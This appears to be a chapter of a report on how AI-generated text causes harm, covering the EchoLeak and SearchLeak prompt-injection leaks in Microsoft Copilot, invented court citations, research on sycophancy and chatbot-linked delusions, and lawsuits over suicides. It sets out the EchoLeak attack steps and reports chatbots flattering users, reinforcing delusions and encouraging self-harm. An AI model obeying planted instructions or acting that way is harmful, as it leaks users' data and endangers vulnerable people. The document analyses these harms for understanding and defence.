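When a model invents a package name, someone still has to run the install command. But when a program displays or runs a model's answer without checking it, the text can take effect without anyone deciding to act on it.

Web pages mix words for people to read with instructions for the browser, such as "load this image" or "run this script". If a website inserts a chat model's unaltered answer into a page, the browser will carry out any instructions it contains. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a bank's customer-service chatbot whose answers can carry a script into a customer's browser. The same problem arises when a program passes a model's text to a database as a query or to an operating system as a command.

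A program should treat the model's text as untrusted, check that it has the expected form, and convert any characters that a browser or database could otherwise interpret as instructions. Programmers have known these precautions for decades. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that the model usually doesn't create the weakness, but passes an attacker's influence on to a part of the software that already didn't adequately check its input. The paper cites an earlier search that found 20 flaws of this general kind in 11 frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to connect language models to other software.

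The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked. Leaving out the tricks that got past Microsoft's filters, the sequence was:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the AI, worded like ordinary business correspondence.
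2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the outsider's email along with confidential documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes the web address of an image, with a confidential detail inside the address.
4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the detail with it, to the outsider's server.

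The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails by itself, so a reviewer who asked only whether the system could take actions might have judged it safe. The model only produced text, and a display program, which nobody would call an agent, carried out the remaining steps.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and both companies published the details in June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek, but found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first case of an attacker's instructions causing a concrete data leak in a commercial AI system, though the only known attack was a test by the researchers who reported the flaw.

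In June 2026, after the fix, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot's search tool that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot had a safeguard that made instructions in an answer harmless, and it worked as designed, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already sent the request when the safeguard took effect, perhaps a second too late.

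Microsoft fixed SearchLeak too and again found no sign of misuse. In August it patched another flaw that Varonis had found, which let a specially written link extract users' data, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

Repairs like these show the advantage of a company running its model itself, since one change on Microsoft's servers protected every customer. They prevent future leaks but can't retrieve information that has already leaked. How much that matters depends on what was leaked. SearchLeak could have exposed one-time login codes, which are useless after a few minutes, and meeting notes and company files, which may stay sensitive for years.

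### Invented citations in court

Courts offer the best count of real errors in AI-written text, because lawyers have to name their sources and opponents have a strong reason to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case decided in June 2023, a lawyer relied on ten pieces of case law that ChatGPT had made up, according to Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

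The publicity didn't stop others. By late December 2025 the database held about 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. Part of the growth may come from judges learning to check, and AI use has also grown, so the figures don't show that any one model makes more mistakes than before.

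They also can't show how many inventions go unnoticed. A case enters the database only after a court has written about it, so every entry is an error that somebody caught. Even the known cases are hard to keep up with. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that its sample of American lawyers from the database was out of date almost as soon as it had finished.

Courts can correct most of these errors. They can ignore the false citation and make the lawyer pay, and a higher court can reverse a ruling that relied on it. But judges complain that this work distracts them from the cases themselves, and a client whose lawyer has lost the court's trust may never get a fair second hearing. If nobody notices the false citation until after an eviction or a deportation, a successful appeal may not restore what the person had.

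Courts have begun to require checks before a document reaches the judge. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they name exist and that the citations are accurate. Specialised software doesn't remove the need for these checks. In a 2025 study that the library cites, legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

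Even a court that catches an invented case can help preserve it. A judge may quote the false citation in the ruling to explain what the lawyer did wrong, and the ruling then goes into the databases where other lawyers and AI systems look for precedents. The companies that run those databases have had to decide how to display citations to cases that never existed.

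## Emotional harm in trials, usage data and medical records

Emotional harm often can't be traced to a single line of text, whereas a judge who finds an invented citation can strike it out. A chat model may send a lonely or frightened person thousands of friendly messages over several months, few of them alarming by themselves. By the end, the person may have stopped seeing friends or come to believe that the security services are watching the house.

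The most serious reports involve delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, and psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions. Newspapers call the pattern "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that this isn't an established diagnosis. The review adds that reports of people falling ill while using a chatbot can't show that the chatbot caused the illness.

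### How conversations might cause harm

Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. One reason is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. That category is broad, since it includes messages that summarised what the user had just said, as a therapist might. But 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which is harder to excuse. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people who come to no harm receive less flattery.

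*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that even a user who weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory recommends can become confident of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still pick the truths that suit the user. AI models misled people in much the same way in the conspiracy experiments.

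An experiment supports a milder version of the claim. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people told an AI their side of a real situation from their lives. When the researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, people came away less inclined to act considerately towards others and more inclined to depend on the AI.

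Another proposed mechanism is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), many safety tests would miss this because they consist of one message with an obvious warning sign. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots professed love or claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. Conversations typically continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Talk of love may keep people chatting, or the people who chat longest may be the ones who bring it up.

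A longer conversation can also help, because it gives the model more information. One study cited in the safeguarding paper found that models were more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had disclosed it several times. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its newest models at the time behaved as intended in over 95% of a set of difficult long conversations. Developers can evidently reduce the weakness in long conversations, but haven't eliminated it. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots the histories of real conversations from 18 people who had become caught up in delusions, and the chatbots still behaved in ways that Moore and colleagues had linked to harm.

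Relying on a chatbot may also reduce people's contact with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship was associated with less human contact and lower well-being. However, almost two thirds of the original group had dropped out, and people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to chatbots for that reason.

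The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. These users met more people in person than a comparison group that gave up AI for one day, and some reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of the participants, so a chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when nobody treats it as a friend.

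### What trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

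By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with real people. Both changes are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, because everyone in the trial used one and the season or a holiday could have had the same effect. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

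The comparison between text and voice is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak. For the same amount of use, people who typed were slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who spoke, so text is not obviously the safer medium. The researchers took their final measurements in week four, as the trial ended, so they could not tell whether any of these effects lasted.

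Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation every weekday with a model the researchers had adjusted to be warmer or colder. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. This second group comes close to a control group without a chatbot, which the earlier trial lacked.

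Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. People's sadness at ending a conversation was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer models than with the colder ones, and the gap widened over the month. People at first found the warmer models 11 points more engaging, but this difference shrank to 4 points. They were becoming more attached to the warmer models while enjoying them less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues compare to the early stages of dependence.

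A smaller trial is more reassuring about dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to three weeks of either Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or word games. Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). At a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

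Zhao and colleagues' trial of 625 people is the most informative about what happens after use stops. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained and was, if anything, slightly larger.

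This suggests that any loneliness that ordinary use causes can recede within weeks. But 76% of the group that gave up AI answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the comparison group, which could explain part of the difference. The group that gave up AI also reported still using it less than before, so the benefit may have lasted only because of that lower use.

Chatbots built for therapy have done better. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using one than people on a waiting list. The trial is evidence of benefit, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because some people improve simply from receiving attention and expecting to get better.

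### What companies can see

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the figure for suicidal planning into people:

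0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

This figure counts distress expressed in conversations with a chatbot. It doesn't distinguish people who were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT from anyone it drove to despair or anyone it persuaded to ring a friend. A crisis helpline would record a far higher rate among its callers, but that wouldn't mean the helpline had caused their distress. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how many of the 1.2 million would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and how the rest fared afterwards.

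The count is also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease and a test wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people, out of a million people it will flag at most 100 who are ill and about 1,000 who are not. But people who never mention their distress to ChatGPT don't appear in the figures.

OpenAI also tested its models' responses to more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The automated test scored 91% of the new model's responses as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% is therefore not the failure rate in ordinary use.

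*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. About 0.076% of the 1.5 million, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Usually Claude had agreed with something the user already believed, such as an elaborate story of persecution; less often, it had invented something itself. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily, though not 76,000 different people, since one person may have dozens of them.

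The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, roughly 700 of the 1.5 million. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. But the researchers couldn't contact the users to check, and they don't know whether a friend or an internet forum would have given better advice.

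Users rated the potentially distorting conversations more highly than average. The four conditions for correction require somebody to notice the error first, and these users mostly seemed pleased, so they may not have noticed one.

### What psychiatric records show

In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the records ran from September 2022 to June 2025 and that 126 patients' notes mentioned a chatbot. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions got worse in 11 cases, the largest group. In six, chatbots seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts or patients asked about ways to hurt themselves, and five patients with eating disorders used chatbots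 to fixate on calories.

Almost as many patients, 32, had used chatbots in ways that looked helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 had used them to organise practical tasks. So the notes don't suggest that chatbots harm most of the psychiatric patients who use them.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg because doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots. He is probably right that many more patients use them. But the share who were harmed may be lower among the unrecorded cases, since a doctor is more likely to record ChatGPT use that seems to be part of the problem. The researchers accept that some patients might have got worse even without a chatbot.

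A larger American search found a lower rate. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, covered 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. The rate is lower partly because they looked only for psychosis, whereas the Danish researchers counted any psychiatric harm. Bergson and colleagues say their figure agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the comparison is weak because OpenAI's estimates cover possible symptoms among all its users in one week, while the Vanderbilt figure covers chatbot-related cases among the hospital's patients over more than three years.

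Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned a harmless use of AI. This is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and the researchers classed only three as previously healthy people in whom a chatbot had brought on new symptoms. In 18 cases, the chatbot had amplified symptoms that were already present. Doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode, and so hear about a chatbot more often.

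In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe one patient whose psychosis had several causes. The chatbot reinforced the patient's delusions and may have affected their engagement with treatment, but the doctors did not consider it the primary cause.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians who read the reports identified delusions in 102. A third of the 185 reports described a relationship breakdown and 17% described a job loss. Four described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and the percentages don't apply to users in general because the people who sent reports did so because they blamed a chatbot.

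Relatives and friends mentioned loss of insight (the person no longer recognising that anything was wrong) far more often than users did. That is to be expected, but it counts against the view that readers will spot a chatbot's errors. In these cases someone else has to notice, but more than half of the reports described a person who had withdrawn from others.

### Small averages and rare disasters

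The trials found small average effects, while the medical records and families' reports describe disasters. Both can be accurate, because if one participant in 1,000 went from the bottom of the four-point loneliness scale to the top, the group's average would rise by only 0.003 points.

Like the Active Site trial, these trials are too small to rule out rare effects. If nobody in a four-week trial of 981 people became psychotic, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 981, or about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Among 800 million users, that would be 2.4 million people, though nothing suggests the real figure is anywhere near this high.

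Trial participants also use chatbots differently from the people in the reports. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged just over five minutes a day for four weeks. Among the reports to the Human Line Project that gave a duration, the median length of use was 12 months, and 42 of the 185 described the use as intensive. An ethics board would not let researchers assign someone with a history of psychosis to a year of nightly conversations with a flattering chatbot.

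Usage data and medical records cover enough people to reveal rare cases, but usage data seldom show whether a user became ill, and medical records seldom include the conversation. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. A company introducing a new model could go further by giving it to a random half of its users first. If enough users agreed to share their health records, researchers could compare psychiatric admissions in the two halves. Such a study could detect a rare harm and show that the model caused it.

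### What recedes and what remains

The loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial seems to recede when people change their habits. It is less certain that attachment fades, because none of the trials of warmer or companion chatbots has shown how people feel months after losing one. Taking the chatbot away, the obvious correction, may hurt some people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of losing an AI companion probably vary as much as the effects of having one, since some users get real support from the relationship.

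Delusions can fade too, although evidence on recovery is limited. Of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, only 8 mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms. The form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery, so most of the other outcomes are unknown. In the 84 reports that gave a duration, symptoms had typically lasted four months. Even someone who recovers fully in that time may have lost their job and their partner, and although a new job can make up for part of this, the partner may not come back.

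A lasting illness is harder to attribute to a chatbot. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had schizophrenia, which often persists for life, and most or all of them might have developed it without using a chatbot. A chatbot could still make the outcome permanently worse without causing the illness. If it tells someone for six months that their neighbours are spying on them, that person may see a doctor six months later than they otherwise would. People who wait longer for treatment tend to recover less well.

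Later improvements to a model can't undo a death. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Across all the logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Most of the conversations with an identifiable model involved GPT-4o. Newer models score better on OpenAI's tests, and this improvement protects people who are in danger now.

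## Court cases over deaths and delusions

Families who sue over a death often quote the conversations that came before it, so court files contain detail that usage data and medical records lack. But how much a court document can prove depends on how far the case had progressed when it was written. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first such cases in the United States, ended in a settlement.

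### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline. He died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she alleged that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot, and that she found out only after his death. She also alleged that the chatbot, modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that he had been struggling with his mental health.

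A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, establishes only what one side alleges. Any messages it quotes are unlikely to be invented, because the defendant can check them against its own records, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress and deceptive trade practices (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred it.

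When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Denying the motion lets the case continue but doesn't mean that the judge believes the allegations.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in a conversation. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A model trained to be agreeable is harder to classify, because the training is a design choice whose effects appear only in what the model writes.

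Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. This left the question open, despite the headline about a "product, not speech". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, people harmed by its text may have no remedy in cases where people harmed by an agent deleting a file would have one.

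The plaintiffs' lawyers put more weight on other parts of the order. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, notes that Conway found Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. It also notes the finding that the court had jurisdiction over the two founders. The finding about Google was again about the complaint, and Google had not yet had to respond to any evidence.

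The parties settled before the case reached a jury. They told the court on 7 January 2026, and Conway dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public.

A settlement shows that each side preferred a deal to the risk of a trial. A company might settle because its documents look bad, or to avoid the cost and publicity of fighting a bereaved mother in court. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that a defendant who would eventually win on the law may first have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. If a case settles, the public may never see those records, though they would be some of the best evidence of what the company knew.

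### A bankruptcy nine months later

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, as well as potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It plans to keep running while it looks for a buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

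Character.ai was losing a great deal of money even apart from the lawsuits (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The filing doesn't show how much the lawsuits and the other losses each contributed to the bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people whose claims haven't settled have to wait alongside its other creditors for a share of whatever is left. Some harms from chatbots, such as lost wages or the cost of treatment, can in principle be compensated, but only if somebody can pay. That is one reason the plaintiffs cared so much about keeping Google in the case.

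### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that he had used ChatGPT as an outlet for his distress, and that it had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him technical information about methods. According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents blame ChatGPT's design and a lack of effective safeguards.

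OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, filed that November, the company said Raine had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Much of the legal argument is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, Raine's parents can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused harm but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), which describes such suits as attempts to apply familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the parents could still pursue their negligence claim, but they would have to show that OpenAI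 failed to take reasonable care.

In February 2026 a California court grouped Raine's case with 11 others so that one judge could handle them all. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), addresses where judges should hear the cases, not who is right. The motion for the order discussed eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) rightly warns that the motion is partisan.

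Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from 1 December, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. None of the cases described here has produced a verdict, and no court seems yet to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or delusions.

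A verdict would be stronger evidence than anything so far, because a jury would hear both sides' witnesses and see the whole conversation. To find for the parents, the jury would have to decide that their account was more likely true than not. It would not have to decide that ChatGPT was the only cause, because California law generally requires only that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. One verdict would not show how often such harm happens.

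Until then, most rulings will be procedural and easy to misread. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Seeborg decided only that the case did not have to wait for a similar one in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

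OpenAI has a further defence when the victim is not the user. A woman who sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The people at risk in such a case never see the conversation, so they can't notice anything wrong with it, and a correction would have to change the gunman's mind or bring in the police.

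### The states' lawsuits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit. These eight states share the same lawyers, and long passages in their complaints are identical, so the suits are closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent ones. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon sued OpenAI in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

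The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms the states cite, including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

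OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that every suing state except Arizona has a Republican attorney general. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. The states therefore had good reason to think that this kind of case can bring in money.

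A state that sues over deception usually has to prove that a company misled consumers, but may not have to prove that the product killed a particular person. This makes the states' suits easier to win than Raine's, but less informative about irreversible harm. Even if Iowa won on every claim about advertising, the result would not show whether ChatGPT causes suicides.

These complaints present text as at least as dangerous as the actions of AI agents. They put conversations first and add a section on agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, citing OpenAI's admissions. Only Iowa makes a separate claim about agent testing.

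### Advice about a medicine

Most of the death cases involve long relationships between a user and a chatbot, but a suit filed in late October 2026 concerns medical advice. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who died earlier that year, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

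If the allegation is true and she followed the schedule, her case closely resembles that of the man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with warfarin. Such harm can happen without flattery, romance or delusion. Doctors often write plans for cutting down a medicine, so a patient has little reason to distrust one that looks professional. Stopping anti-seizure medicine too fast can cause seizures, some of them fatal, and the danger may appear only after several days in which the plan seems to be working.

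The short allegation doesn't establish whether she told ChatGPT that a doctor had already advised her to stop taking her medicine, or whether she ignored a warning in the same answer. It also doesn't establish that stopping caused her death, since people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed. The court would need to settle all three points. The conversation should resolve the first two, and medical evidence may help with the third.

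Another plaintiff, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He could still get treatment after finding out that the advice was wrong, and he survived.

### What the transcripts can and can't prove

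A full transcript with times can show who first mentioned death, what the chatbot replied, and how long the person kept talking afterwards. For example, according to the complaint over the death of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, Shamblin indicated at about four in the morning on the day he died that it was time to die, and ChatGPT responded with an affectionate farewell. No psychiatric record could show that sequence so precisely. If the quoted exchange is accurate and complete, it is very strong evidence that the model failed, whatever caused the death.

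It is much harder to show that the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. The plaintiffs differ widely in how ill they were beforehand. One has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged manic thinking that led to a suicide attempt (Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). He might have become manic without ChatGPT, but his illness doesn't rule it out as a cause, because an agreeable chatbot may do the most damage to users with conditions like his.

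The number of lawsuits is almost useless for estimating how common the harm is. Lawyers look for cases with shocking transcripts and sympathetic plaintiffs, and a family that can't unlock a relative's phone may never learn that a transcript exists. Lawsuits also leave out the cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

Nor is it surprising that some people who die by suicide have used ChatGPT. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. Applied to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, that gives

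0.00009 × 800,000,000 = 72,000 suicides a year

even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The true figure could be quite different, since users aren't a cross-section of the world's population. But among so many deaths, some would follow conversations that look terrible in hindsight. Thirty-three lawsuits are compatible with a chatbot that causes a few dozen deaths, with one that causes thousands, and with one that prevents more than it causes. The cases are much better evidence about how a chatbot can fail someone than about how often it does.

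The delusion cases have similar limits, though living plaintiffs can testify. In October 2026 Mariah Hill and Garrett Works each alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. In a Tech Justice Law press release (2026), their lawyers write that both are recovering but have scars that "may" never heal, which leaves open whether the harm is permanent. If the allegations are true, part of the harm has already proved reversible, and doctors could examine both plaintiffs over the next few years to see how much remains.

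### Mathias Habib and the four conditions

The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, gives enough dates to test the four conditions for correction. His father's allegations, as Focal News reports them, run as follows:

- Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023, for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family saw no danger in it.
- After he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted.
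- In late March 2026 he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. ChatGPT carried on the conversation, alerted nobody, and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers.
- On 22 April he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT complied. He died that month.

Tech Justice Law says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These claims make the case for causation stronger than in many of the other suits, but they come from one side, and some teenagers hide depression from everyone. OpenAI's general defence in the grouped cases is that ChatGPT is a service.

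If the sequence is accurate, the first condition was not met, because nobody who could have helped noticed the danger. Habib's parents could not see the conversations. He was the only reader, and by then he may have found the ideas convincing. The words were plain enough for software to detect. The second condition, a correction before anyone acts, could have been met in the roughly four weeks between his question and the exchange about the posts, but no correction came. The third required help to reach Habib himself. No correction could meet the fourth after his death.

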